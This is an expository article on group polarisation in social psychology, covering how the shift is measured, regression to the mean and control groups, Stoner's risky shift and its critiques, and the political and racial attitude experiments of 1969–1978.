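# Group polarisation and its replication record: how far discussion pushes groups to extremes

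## What group polarisation is and how it is measured

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way on a question to lean further that way, on average, after discussing it together. For example, five neighbours who mildly favour a new cycle lane might strongly favour it after a discussion, while a group that mildly opposes it might end up firmly against it. Social psychologists discovered the effect in the 1960s in experiments on risk-taking, and researchers have since looked for it in political discussion, citizens' juries and social media.

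A group polarises only if its average moves further towards the side it already favoured. If the average moves towards the middle of the scale, or past it to the other side, the group has moderated, however large the change. Because the definition concerns the average, a group can polarise even when some members do not move or move the other way.

### The standard experiment

Each participant first answers a question in private by marking a point on a scale, such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher then forms small discussion groups. In the clearest version, the groups are like-minded, with all or nearly all members starting on the same side. After the discussion, each member marks the scale again in private. If the group's average answer is now further from the midpoint of the scale, on the same side as before, the group has polarised.

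Early experimenters often skipped members' private ratings after discussion and used the group's joint decision, which was easier to collect. *Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) reviewed the ten studies of attitudes and judgments then in print. In eight of them, the group, usually four people, had to agree unanimously on one position, which served as the "after" measurement. This design measures a choice shift, the difference between a group's joint decision and the average of its members' earlier private choices. People can agree to a joint decision that they do not privately hold. Three of the studies also collected private ratings after the consensus, and Lamm and colleagues report that the shift persisted in those ratings.

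A group's joint decision can also be a misleading guide to how its members' private opinions changed. In *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, Souma, Shibata and colleagues (2026) had 128 Japanese students discuss, in groups of four, whether soil removed after the Fukushima nuclear accident should go outside the prefecture for final disposal. In one group, all four members started in favour and the group decided to approve, but their private ratings afterwards averaged a full point less extreme on a six-point scale and were more spread out than before.

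Researchers use the terms "choice shift" and "group polarization" inconsistently. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, use "choice shift" for any change in a group's average attitude and "group polarization" only for changes in the direction of the initial lean. *Choice Shift in Opinion Network Dynamics*, a physics conference abstract, treats the two terms as synonyms. Readers who see "choice shift" therefore need to check whether the second measurement was a joint decision or a set of private answers.

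### Convergence, and divergence between camps

Discussion also tends to reduce the spread of views within a group. This is called convergence, and it can happen whether or not the average moves. It often accompanies polarisation, and the two are easy to confuse because a group that ends up unanimous looks more committed than before, even if its average has not changed.

In everyday political use, "polarisation" means a growing distance between two opposed groups. Koudenburg and Kashima (2021), in *A Polarized Discourse*, define it as a state in which a society's opinions divide and partisan groups form around the division, and they explicitly distinguish this from group polarisation. Their index sorts answers into five categories and gives weight only to pairs of people on opposite sides of the middle one. A discussion group that moves from five people answering "agree" to five answering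 "strongly agree" would therefore score zero before and after.

Other measures of polarisation can fall when a group becomes more extreme. In *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016) distinguish nine senses of the word, all of them features of how attitudes are distributed. The simplest is spread, the difference between the highest and lowest attitudes in the population. If a like-minded group becomes more extreme and ends up unanimous, its spread falls to zero, so by that measure it has become less polarised.

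Some authors use the psychologists' term for the political phenomenon. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) study "group polarisation" in simulated societies, and count a society as polarised when at least one member is almost certain that a claim is true and at least one other is almost certain that it is false. A society whose members all moved to the same extreme would not qualify. Hahn and colleagues note that the two uses "will often be at odds".

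Group polarisation and political polarisation are connected, which is probably why citations for them get mixed up. *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* (2024) argues that group polarisation can cause political polarisation, because each camp talks mostly to itself and becomes more extreme, which widens the gap between them. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but camps can also draw apart without any discussion group polarising, if one camp changes its mind while the other does not, or if people switch sides. A widening political gap is therefore poor evidence about the effects of discussion, and a shift in laboratory groups of four does not by itself explain a divided electorate.

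### Putting a number on the shift

Souma and colleagues take their measure from Luskin and colleagues, who devised it for deliberative polls: events at which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, talks in moderated groups and questions experts, with surveys before and after. Views run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the neutral point, and the shift is

P = S × (mean after − mean before)

where S is +1 if the group's average starts above 0.5 and −1 if it starts below. A positive P is polarisation and a negative P is moderation. A companion measure, H, captures convergence: the standard deviation of the group's views before discussion (a measure of how far members typically lie from their average) minus the standard deviation after it. H is positive when views draw together.

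Take a scale from 1 to 10, whose midpoint is 5.5, and a group whose members start at 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. Their average is 7.4 and their standard deviation about 1.02. If the scale allows decimals, several things could happen:

| Ratings after discussion | Mean after | P, in points | P, as share of scale | H, in points | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 | 0% | 1.02 | Convergence only |
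| All at 8 | 8.0 | +0.6 | 6.7% | 1.02 | Convergence and polarisation |
| Each member up by 0.6 | 8.0 | +0.6 | 6.7% | 0 | Polarisation only |
| All at 7 | 7.0 | −0.4 | −4.4% | 1.02 | Convergence and moderation |

The share of scale is the shift divided by the full range of possible answers. Here the answers run from 1 to 10, so the range is 9 and a shift of 0.6 points is 6.7%. The formula gives the same number when the answers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The share of scale allows rough comparison between a study with seven answer options and one with a hundred.

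The factor S prevents outward shifts by groups on opposite sides of the midpoint from cancelling out. Suppose a second group starts at 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 3.6, and all its members end at 3. Its average has fallen by 0.6, but because it started below the midpoint, S is −1 and P is again +0.6. Without S, the two groups' changes would average to zero, even though both groups moved away from the midpoint and the gap between their averages grew from 3.8 points to 5.

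S depends on the side where each group starts. Some older studies instead used the side that the whole sample favoured, and this choice can alter a result. Lamm and colleagues give the example of a sample that leans towards agreement but contains one group averaging −0.5, on the disagreeing side. If that group moves to −1.0, it has become more extreme on its own side, but it shifts the whole sample's average towards the middle. A significant result is easier to get using each group's own side than using the sample's.

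A positive P need not mean that anybody has become more extreme. Lamm and colleagues show this with four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. The one dissenter moves to 0 and the others stay where they are. The group's average rises from 1.5 to 2.0, which is polarisation of half a point, or 5% of the scale, but the members' average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2.0. This ambiguity does not arise if every member starts and finishes on the same side of neutral, because the average distance from neutral then equals the distance of the average from neutral. This is a good reason to prefer studies of groups with no dissenters.

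Results from single groups are also very noisy. Souma and colleagues print P for each of their 32 groups, and the values run from −3.25 to +2.00 on a scale with a range of 5. The groups moved by an average of 1.17 points in either direction, almost a quarter of the scale, but the average P, which takes direction into account, is only 0.09 points, or about 2% of the scale. Only nine of these groups began unanimous, so this is not a fair test of like-minded discussion, but it does show that we can learn little from an anecdote about one committee that talked itself into an extreme position.

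### Regression to the mean, and the need for a control group

People's answers to the same question vary a little from one time to the next, because of mood, attention or how they read the scale. If a researcher recruits only people who mark 8 or higher out of 10, some of them will hold that view steadily, but others usually mark 7 and will probably do so the next time. People who usually mark 8 but marked 7 that day were not recruited, so their return to 8 can't offset the drop. The second average is therefore lower than the first even without any discussion.

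Regression to the mean hides polarisation in groups picked for their extreme answers. If discussion pushes the average up by 0.6 points and regression pulls it down by 0.5, a simple before-and-after comparison shows a shift of only 0.1.

Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) showed in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* that regression toward the mean can look like social influence. They asked 54 women to rate the attractiveness of 180 faces and later, without warning, to rate them all again. After each first rating, half of the women saw what a supposed group of earlier participants had answered, and their second ratings moved towards that figure. For the other half, the computer generated a group answer but never displayed it, and their second ratings also moved towards it. High first ratings were usually paired with a lower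 group figure and low ones with a higher figure, so ordinary drift back to the middle looked like conformity. The effect was larger among the women who saw the group's answers, and only this comparison could show that some of the influence was real.

The formula for P has a small bias of the same kind, even where nobody selects extreme groups. Suppose a group's settled average is exactly 0.5. If chance puts its first reading at 0.52, S is +1, the second reading most likely falls back to 0.5, and P is −0.02. If chance puts the first reading at 0.48, S is −1, the second reading most likely rises to 0.5, and P is again −0.02. Groups near the midpoint therefore tend to show slight moderation even when their settled average hasn't changed. Souma and colleagues use a rule that errs in the other direction, counting any movement by a group that starts exactly on the midpoint as polarisation.

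A control group corrects for regression. Its members are randomly assigned from the same pool and give both ratings at the same interval, but do not discuss the question in between. Regression affects both groups equally, so subtracting the controls' shift from the discussion groups' shift gives the effect of discussion. In the example above, the controls would fall by 0.5 and the discussion groups would rise by 0.1, so the estimate would be the true 0.6.

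Controls also guard against the opposite mistake, because things other than discussion can make attitudes more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that merely repeating one's attitude can do this, and people in a discussion often repeat themselves. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018), the control group received the same information and counter-arguments as the discussion group but had no social contact. Eight percent of the controls changed their opinion, and some of the others came to hold theirs more strongly or less strongly. If a study hands out briefing papers before a discussion and has no such control group, its results can't show how much of the change came from the discussion.

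Lamm and colleagues cite three early studies in which people answered twice without any discussion, and the repetition had no effect in any of them. Answering twice is therefore unlikely to have produced the shifts in those three studies. These results are little evidence about studies that ran no such check, or that used other questions and other ways of choosing people.

A control group without discussion lets researchers measure the effect of talking, but not whether that effect depends on talking to people who agree. To test that, they also need mixed groups, with members from both sides of the question. In *Deliberation and Polarization* (2026), for example, 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, in like-minded or mixed groups. Some groups had to decide unanimously, while others took the median proposal. Varying the decision rule is useful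 because pressure to agree can move a joint decision on its own.

### Kinds of replication

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible with new people. For group polarisation, that means using the same questions, group size and instructions about whether to reach agreement. If the shift appears again, the first result was probably not due to chance in sampling. But a direct replication can also repeat the original study's flaws, such as having no control group or using a scale on which the groups had almost no room to become more extreme.

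Conceptual replications test the same idea by other means, for example by replacing questions about risk with questions about politics. Success is more impressive in these studies because it suggests that the effect does not depend on one questionnaire. Failure is harder to interpret, since the effect may be absent or the new materials may have been bad at producing it. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* used both close and conceptual replications to test a related claim, that people's political views become less extreme when they have to explain how a policy works. Its two close replications of one experiment had 306 and 405 participants, and a further study of 343 combined a close and a conceptual replication of another. All were preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before collecting the data, and all failed to reproduce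 the finding. Because the close replications failed too, a change of materials could not explain the result.

A re-analysis applies a different measure or statistical model to existing data, which can reveal that a conclusion depended on the original method of analysis. Lamm and colleagues describe an early case in research on group polarisation. In 1966 Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach measured how far each individual stood from neutral before and after discussion, and found no increase; if anything, people became less extreme. Five years later Willem Doise used the same data to measure how far each group's *average* stood from neutral, and found that it had increased. Both results can be correct. As the four-person example shows, when dissenters give way, the group's average moves further from neutral while individuals' distance from neutral falls.

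## Stoner's risky shift and what became of it, 1961–1973

Research on group polarisation began with the narrower question of whether groups take more risk than individuals. Earlier work had suggested that individuals make more extreme judgments than groups, so psychologists expected a group to settle near the average of what its members would have risked alone. But in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at the School of Industrial Management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stoner (1961) compared decisions people made alone with those they reached together and found that the group decisions were riskier.

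### The choice dilemmas questionnaire

This finding came from what is now usually called the choice dilemmas questionnaire, a set of short stories that Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan had developed in 1959. In each story, someone must choose between a safe option and a risky one that would turn out better if it succeeded.

One story concerns an electrical engineer with a wife and child. His job is secure and comes with a good pension, but his modest salary is unlikely to rise much. A small new company offers him higher pay and perhaps a share in the business, though nobody knows whether the company will last. The participant advises the engineer by marking the lowest chance of the company's survival at which he should take the new job. The options are 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 chances in 10, or refusing the job whatever the odds.

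The answer is a threshold. Someone who marks 3 in 10 thinks the engineer should move if the company has at least a 30% chance of surviving, and someone who marks 9 in 10 wants him to stay unless that chance is at least 90%. Lower numbers mean more willingness to take risks. Participants never have to estimate the company's actual chances, so two people who give different answers disagree about how good those chances would have to be.

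Participants first answer alone, then discuss the stories in a small group and agree on an answer to each. The difference between the individual answers and the group's answer is called a choice shift. If a refusal counts as 10 in 10, the answers span nine points, so a group that lowers its threshold from 5 in 10 to 4 in 10 has shifted by 11% of the scale.

A shift towards risk is group polarisation only if the group already leaned towards risk. On this scale, where the midpoint is 5.5, a group whose average moves from 4 to 3 has become riskier and has polarised, because it has moved further from the midpoint. A group that moves from 7 to 6 has also become riskier, but it has moderated. Stoner's original claim covered both cases, because it was about shifts towards risk regardless of which side the group had favoured.

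The midpoint is also an awkward dividing line between risk and caution in these stories. Requiring a 6 in 10 chance of success might be reckless if failure means death and timid if it means losing a game of chess. Researchers can't tell from the number alone which way a group leans on a particular story, so they have to judge partly from the story itself or from how other people usually answer it.

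### The early replications

The result was easy to repeat. In *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962) considered whether discussion would make decisions more cautious, make them riskier, or lead groups to average their members' views. Using 12 everyday dilemmas, they found that the groups' agreed answers tended to be riskier than the average of their members' individual answers.

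Early studies found the shift both in joint decisions and in the answers that members gave privately after the discussion, even when researchers collected those answers two to six weeks later. People who had merely gone along with the group would have had little reason to keep its answer for that long.

The finding also held outside the usual student samples. Burt, Kogan and Wallach (1967), in *Group Risk Taking and Field Dependence-Independence of Group Members*, grouped adult men by field dependence, which is how strongly a person's perception of something depends on its surroundings. Both the field-dependent and the field-independent groups shifted towards risk on average. The field-dependent groups that talked longer tended to shift further.

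By the end of the decade the risky shift had become a standard finding. Michael (1968), in *Risk Taking in Individual and Group Decision Making*, a critical review written as a master's thesis in Canada, accepted that the great majority of later studies had confirmed Stoner's result, but objected that nearly all of them had used the same questionnaire. Testing new participants could show that the shift was not peculiar to MIT management students, but not that it would also occur with different questions, since any quirk in the stories or the answer scale would recur in every replication.

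### Dilemmas that move groups towards caution

The first serious evidence against the claim that discussion makes groups take more risk came from the questionnaire itself. In its story about a couple considering marriage despite recent quarrels, groups tended to demand better odds of a happy marriage than their members had demanded alone. Researchers then wrote new stories that had the same effect. In one, a man about to board a plane has severe abdominal pain and must decide whether to fly anyway or give up the trip and see a doctor. Groups discussing his case reliably became more cautious.

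The same stories kept producing caution. If discussion pushed groups towards risk on every question and chance occasionally hid the effect, the exceptions would have varied between studies, falling on the engineer in one and the marriage in the next. A general preference for risk in groups therefore cannot explain the pattern, however often the average over the whole questionnaire comes out risky.

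Frode Nordhöy reported some shifts towards caution in 1962, a year after Stoner's thesis on the risky shift. Stoner then made the direction of the shift the subject of his doctoral thesis at MIT, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts in group decisions*, and published further work on it in 1968. He found that groups shifted towards risk on stories where people's values ordinarily favour the risky choice, and towards caution where they favour safety. Most people admire an engineer who takes a chance on a promising company, for example, but few admire a man who risks trouble with his appendix to go on holiday.

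Stoner, who discovered the risky shift, also helped to replace it with a better description. Discussion strengthens an existing tendency, which was towards risk on most of the stories in the original questionnaire. This is much closer to how psychologists now define group polarisation, and it suggested that the effect might not be specific to risk. Experiments on political and racial attitudes soon tested that idea.

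Even the revised description has limits. In a thesis at Michigan State University, Jerold Hale varied the type of dilemma and how ambiguous the situation was. People's first answers were less extreme when ambiguity was high, and the groups' decisions shifted only when it was low. This fits the idea that discussion shifts a group only when its members already lean clearly one way, but it also means that a suitable dilemma does not guarantee a shift.

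### Cartwright's critiques

Dorwin Cartwright, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, explained what the cautious items meant for the whole research programme. His 1971 article, *Risk Taking by Individuals and Groups*, assessed the studies that had used choice dilemmas. In 1973 he returned to them as a case study of how a scientific field makes or fails to make progress.

Cartwright objected first to the field's dependence on a single questionnaire. Its stories are hypothetical, participants are advising a stranger, and their answers have no consequences for anyone. Michael had made similar points in 1968, adding that there were virtually no field studies of permanent groups making complicated decisions with real risks. He also suspected that the usual way of administering the questionnaire was producing the shift. Cartwright (1979) later argued more generally, in *Contemporary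 Social Psychology in Historical Perspective*, that research built on one technique is especially vulnerable to artefacts of method and to theorists' preconceptions.

The widespread use of the same stories also had an advantage, because it let researchers see that the marriage dilemma repeatedly produced different results from the engineer's. If every laboratory had invented its own questions, a cautious result would have been easier to attribute to a local difference in procedure. The larger mistake was to treat one collection of stories as a fair sample of all risky decisions.

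Averaging, which Cartwright criticised next, made that mistake worse. Researchers commonly added up the answers to all 12 stories and reported a single shift, whose direction depended on which stories the questionnaire's designers had included. If ten stories each moved groups by 0.8 points towards risk and two moved them by 0.6 points towards caution, the average shift would be about 0.57 points towards risk, and a reader who saw only this figure would conclude that groups are riskier than individuals. If the questionnaire instead had two stories of the first kind and ten of the second, the average shift would be about 0.37 points towards caution, even though groups responded to each kind of story exactly as before.

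This averaging also makes it hard to give one meaningful figure for the size of the risky shift. A larger sample of groups would make the 0.57 estimate more precise, but it would still be an average for that set of stories.

Cartwright's most damaging criticism was that theorists had spent a decade explaining an effect they had described wrongly. They had asked why groups take more risk than individuals, when the evidence was undermining the claim that groups generally do. One popular theory held that people in a group feel less responsible for a bad outcome and so take more risks. That should apply to the quarrelling couple as much as to the engineer, yet groups became more cautious about the couple. A theory that predicts a shift towards risk on every item can fit the questionnaire's average very well and still be wrong about how discussion changes people's choices.

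### Decisions with something at stake

It was still unclear whether the risky shift occurred outside questionnaires, so researchers gave participants something to win or lose. The early results favoured the original claim. In *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1964) let male college students gain or lose money according to how well they solved problems. Groups that discussed the choice and reached a consensus took more risk than people did without discussion and consensus.

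In *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences*, the same three researchers (Bem, Kogan and Wallach, 1963) had men make choices that could lead to physical pain as well as lost money. The groups' decisions were again riskier than the average of their members' earlier ones, and the members' private decisions afterwards had also become riskier. Other conditions in the study counted against the idea that the men were showing off to one another or wanted company in an unpleasant experience.

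These two experiments are the best evidence that groups favour risk, because neither relied on stories about other people. But both came from the same small team and used only men, and later studies using other tasks had much less consistent results.

In *Group risk-taking under various group decision schemes*, 96 people made a series of 360 choices between a risky and a conservative option, both alone and in groups of three. Some groups decided by majority and others needed unanimity. Joining a group produced a slight shift towards caution. The unanimity rule put strong pressure on members to vote alike, but they kept their overall preferences by coordinating the order of their choices, so that the joint decisions over the whole series matched the amount of risk they were willing to accept. A single group decision would not have revealed this and might have looked like a change of mind.

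In a classroom study, thirty-five students chose the grading system for their own course, first alone and then in a group, and their decisions also became significantly more cautious. The sample was tiny, but the choice affected the students themselves, unlike advice to an imaginary engineer.

In *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, Runyan had 48 groups agree on a gamble on behalf of an outside person, who was real for some groups and hypothetical for others. Whether the person was real made no difference to how much risk the groups took. Groups of friends took more risk than groups of strangers, and groups whose decision was only advisory took more than groups whose decision was binding. Runyan concluded that generalising from hypothetical dilemmas was less unsound than critics had thought. But the experiment compared groups with other groups, so it provides little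 evidence on whether groups in general take more risk than individuals.

Another problem is that willingness to take risks may not be a single trait. *Risky Decisions by Individuals and Groups*, a study in NASA's archive, compared several tasks, and risk-taking on the choice dilemmas seemed unrelated to risk-taking on gambles. Someone who urges the engineer to join the new company is apparently not much more likely than anyone else to make risky bets. If so, a shift on the questionnaire is a poor basis for predicting what an investment committee or a group of gamblers will do.

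The measured shift also depends on the form of the answer. In *Dichotomous choices on life-dilemma problems, subjective expected utility, and the group shift*, people answered dilemmas before and after either a discussion or a control procedure. They gave the lowest probability of success they would accept and said yes or no to whether the character should take the risk. Discussion shifted the probabilities but hardly changed the yes-or-no answers. A group that lowers its threshold from 5 in 10 to 4 in 10 changes its advice only when the real chance of success lies between 40% and 50%. Most real committees have to say yes or no, so a clear shift on the questionnaire could leave nearly all their decisions unchanged.

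Economists later compared groups with individuals using lotteries with fixed, known prizes and probabilities. Groups have tended to take more risk than individuals in most choices between a safe and a risky option, but less in some kinds of lottery. As in the choice dilemmas, the direction of the difference therefore depends on what the group is deciding.

In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (2016), the economists also separated two things that Stoner's design had combined: aggregation, which is the direct effect of the decision rule, and communication among the members. Aggregation can create a choice shift without any communication and without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that five people would accept the engineer's new job at 1, 3, 3, 7 and 9 chances in 10. Their average is 4.6. If they vote by majority on each possible threshold, they will settle on the middle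 answer, 3, which is riskier than the average by 1.6 points. With answers of 1, 3, 7, 7 and 9, the average is 5.4 and the middle answer is 7, so the same rule gives a cautious shift of 1.6 points.

The 2016 experiment included lottery choices with no demonstrably correct answer, and on these the voting rule affected what groups chose but discussion did not. The lotteries were designed to test whether people choose consistently. Someone might, for example, prefer a certain 3,000 euros to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so switching preference violates the standard theory of rational choice. Earlier experiments had found that groups make such switches as often as individuals. These results are only indirect evidence about appetite for risk, but they are a good reason to distrust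 any study that measures a joint decision and attributes the whole shift to discussion.

Stoner's finding that groups tend to shift when they discuss a choice dilemma has replicated, though the direction of the shift depends on the dilemma. The claim that made the finding famous, that groups are generally more willing than individuals to take risks, has not held up.

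## Political and racial attitudes: the experiments of 1969–1978

If discussion strengthens whatever tendency a group starts with, it should also do so on questions unrelated to risk. The social psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni tested this in *The group as a polarizer of attitudes* (1969), the study that gave group polarisation its name. They asked French pupils about politics on a scale with a neutral point at zero, which the choice dilemmas had lacked.

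### De Gaulle and the Americans

The participants were 140 male secondary school pupils, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. They judged 11 statements about Charles de Gaulle, then president of France, and 12 about Americans. *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization* (Turner, 2021) gives the example "American economic aid is always used for political pressure". Pupils answered with a whole number from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and Moscovici and Zavalloni averaged the answers across each set.

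The pupils first answered alone. They then discussed the statements in small groups, which usually had four members in experiments of this period, and each group had to agree unanimously on one number. Afterwards the pupils answered alone again.

Participants began mildly in favour of de Gaulle, averaging 0.90, and the groups agreed on positions that averaged 1.18. Lamm and colleagues report that attitudes towards Americans averaged −0.61 before discussion and −1.09 after, where negative numbers are unfavourable. These shifts of 0.28 and 0.48 points come to 5% and 8% of the scale. A general tendency for discussion to make people warmer, or more critical, cannot explain both shifts, because one average rose and the other fell.

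The second figure in each pair comes from joint decisions, so the differences are choice shifts. But Brauer (2001) notes that the pupils' individual answers afterwards were also more extreme than at the start.

A shift of 0.28 points is small, roughly what would result if, on each statement, one member of every group of four moved up a single step and the other three did not move. That member may not have admired de Gaulle to begin with. The average was 0.90, close enough to neutral that many groups probably contained a critic, and Lamm and colleagues argued that much of the polarisation in the early studies came from such people giving way to a majority. If so, the shift is not evidence that de Gaulle's supporters became more fervent.

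In a third experiment, the pupils rated how favourable each statement was to de Gaulle, rather than reporting their own political views. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of the statements that most pupils considered favourable rose from 5.53 to 5.91, and ratings of the unfavourable ones fell from 2.25 to 1.88. Both shifts are about 6% of the scale, slightly more than the shift in attitudes to de Gaulle himself. Growing enthusiasm for a politician is therefore unlikely to explain the effect fully. Moscovici and Zavalloni suggested that discussion makes people more involved in a question and more certain of their answers, or makes the task more meaningful to them. Any of these could affect judgments as well as attitudes.

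They also found that the pupils used fewer points on the scale after discussion. Willem Doise took this kind of result as a sign that groups think in more clear-cut categories than individuals. Lamm and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, that four people who have to agree on one number will use fewer numbers.

Lamm and colleagues do not list this study among those with a control condition. A 1971 experiment by Andrews and Johnson avoided the problem of repeated answers by having nobody answer beforehand. People read favourable or unfavourable adjectives about a hypothetical teacher and rated the teacher's ability from 0 to 10, some of them after a discussion. Those who had discussed the teacher rated the favourably described one 9.05, against 8.88 from those who had not, and the unfavourably described one 1.63, against 2.16. The first difference is under 2% of the scale, perhaps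 because ratings near 9 leave little room to rise, and the second is about 5%.

### Sorting pupils by prejudice

Moscovici and Zavalloni's groups leaned one way because French pupils in general did. In 1970 the American psychologists David Myers and George Bishop deliberately created like-minded groups. Their high school students filled in the Multifactor Racial Attitude Inventory, a 1967 questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they would refuse to eat with a Black person in a restaurant where people knew them. The researchers then sorted the students by score into groups with high, medium or low prejudice. According to io9's *How To Get Public Opinion On Your Side*, these groups discussed desegregation, school busing and housing covenants, which barred owners from selling or renting to certain groups of people.

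The students rated statements about race relations from −9 to +9 before and after the discussion. They did not have to reach agreement, so the results are not choice shifts.

The way Myers and Bishop sorted the students also makes regression to the mean less of a concern. According to Turner, they grouped the students using an inventory that was separate from the questions that measured the shift. An unusually high score on the inventory that day was therefore no reason to expect a student's answers to the other questions to fall back later.

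Higher numbers on the scale meant less prejudice. The low-prejudice groups rose from 2.94 to 3.41, a shift of 0.47 points or 2.6% of the scale. The high-prejudice groups moved more than twice as far in the opposite direction, ending at −3.01. Discussion polarised both kinds of group and, because they started on opposite sides, also pushed them further apart.

Lamm and colleagues do not tabulate averages for the medium groups, for which the prediction is less clear because students with middling scores need not lean the same way. They do report a difference between the shifts of the high- and low-prejudice groups. The high-prejudice groups accounted for most of the movement, so the evidence that prejudiced students became more prejudiced is stronger than the evidence that tolerant students became more tolerant.

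Myers and Bishop's study was also one of the three early studies with a control condition. Students who answered twice without discussion showed no shift.

Myers and Bishop thought that free discussion of race might do more harm than good, and they advised holding it only after an educational programme. Failing that, they wanted the discussion leader to open with remarks that made the desired comments likely to predominate. This was a lot to conclude from groups that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided, since schools do not usually put their most prejudiced pupils together to discuss race.

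In a second study, published in 1971, Myers and Bishop tested whether individual members also become more extreme. Fourteen groups discussed six hypothetical decisions, each with two options, with responses given on a scale from −3 to +3. Myers and Bishop kept only questions on which the whole sample already averaged more than one point from neutral, so that most members of most groups began on the same side. Members again did not have to agree. Their average distance from neutral increased after discussion, whereas Kogan and Wallach had found no such increase in their data from 1966.

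Dissenters who gave way would most likely have reduced that distance, so some of the people who already agreed with the majority probably came to agree more strongly. This may be partly because 76% of the arguments in these discussions favoured the option that the sample preferred. Lamm and colleagues considered the finding important and wanted somebody to replicate it.

### From results to a general rule

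Studies on other subjects soon followed. In 1969 Doise asked students to evaluate their own school and found that their mildly negative view became more negative. The shift was somewhat larger when they also had to guess what students at a rival school thought of them, but this difference did not appear in their private answers afterwards. In 1972 Gouge and Fraser had people discuss statements on social issues. The table compares these results with the earlier ones, using the averages that Lamm and colleagues report.

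| Study | Question | Scale | Before | After | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | Attitude to de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 4.7% |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | Attitude to Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8.0% |
| Doise | Students' own school | −3 to +3 | −0.34 | −0.60 | 4.3% |
| Myers and Bishop, 1970 | Race relations, low-prejudice groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 2.6% |
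| Gouge and Fraser | Statements most people agreed with | 1 (agree) to 11 | 3.26 | 2.47 | 7.9% |
| Gouge and Fraser | Statements most people disagreed with | 1 (agree) to 11 | 7.33 | 7.56 | 2.3% |

All six averages moved away from the midpoint, each by no more than 8% of the scale. Turner later argued that convergence on coarse answer scales could have produced many such shifts by itself.

By 1973 Lamm and colleagues could report that all ten published studies had found positions becoming more extreme. This count overstates the evidence, because a study can count as support even if only some of its questions showed the effect. Fraser, Gouge and Billig, for example, had found a significant shift on dilemmas where most people favoured risk, but not on those where most favoured caution. The count also leaves out any experiments that found no effect and were never published.

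Myers and Helmut Lamm then drew a general rule from these findings in reviews that Myers's publication list, *Group Influence*, dates to 1975, 1976 and 1978. In the meantime, Myers and his collaborators had also studied attitudes to militarism and pacifism, opinions about illegal behaviour, and simulated juries. The rule, that discussion tends to polarise groups, covered Stoner's risky shifts, the cautious shifts and the political results, which was an improvement on having a separate theory for each.

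However, the rule does not hold for every group. The psychologist Roger Brown used the experiment as a class exercise for many years. He wrote in 1986 that it worked beautifully, but that he had to warn students that some groups would not shift and the effect was not large.

Myers reported in 1982 that groups which start further from neutral tend to shift more. This is plausible, since such groups contain fewer dissenters and so hear fewer objections, but the best-known experiments do not show it. The French pupils were closer to neutral on Americans than on de Gaulle, but shifted more on Americans. Myers and Bishop's high-prejudice groups also started closer to neutral than the low-prejudice groups and shifted more. These comparisons are a poor test of the claim because they are between different topics and different kinds of student, but they are a reason not to treat it as settled.

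Lamm had been more guarded in 1973, when he and his colleagues wrote that it would be misleading to speak of a general shift towards extremity. In the experiments they had reviewed, the shift occurred only when most members of a group began on the same side. The later rule requires only that the group's average lean one way, which can happen even when the group is almost evenly divided. If three people start at +2 and three at −1, their average is +0.5, so the rule predicts a move towards the positive end, but not what will happen to the disagreement between them.

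### Groups split down the middle

In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978), Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein tried to separate two explanations of group polarisation that make the same prediction whenever a majority starts on one side. Their two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, used groups that contained two camps of similar size on opposite sides of a question. The camps should move further apart if people become more extreme by comparing themselves with others, but closer together if people respond to the arguments they hear, as persuasive arguments theory holds, because each camp hears the other's case.

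The camps moved much closer together, an effect Vinokur and Burnstein called "massive". The overall average also made its usual shift towards the side it already favoured, but this shift was small in comparison.

The two effects can occur in the same discussion. Suppose that the three supporters above move from +2 to +1 and the three opponents move from −1 to +0.4. The group's average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the group has polarised by 0.2 points, or about 3% of a scale from −3 to +3. But the distance between the camps shrinks from 3 points to 0.6, and the supporters become less extreme. A researcher who reported only the average would classify this as polarisation and miss the much larger narrowing between the camps, which most people would call a reconciliation.

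Group polarisation therefore depends heavily on who is in the group. Myers and Bishop's high-prejudice groups had no members who could draw the others back towards neutral. When Vinokur and Burnstein put both sides in one group, discussion brought people much closer together. The condition that Lamm and colleagues stated in 1973, that most members must already agree, matters a great deal when predicting the effects of a real discussion.

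In a later experiment by Mäs and Flache (2013), participants exchanged arguments supplied by the researchers, first with people on their own side and then with people on the other. As Turner describes it, each side's average became more extreme during the early rounds, and the two sides moved towards consensus once they started talking to each other. The polarisation produced by one-sided discussion was evidently not fixed, at least over a few rounds and with arguments new to the participants.

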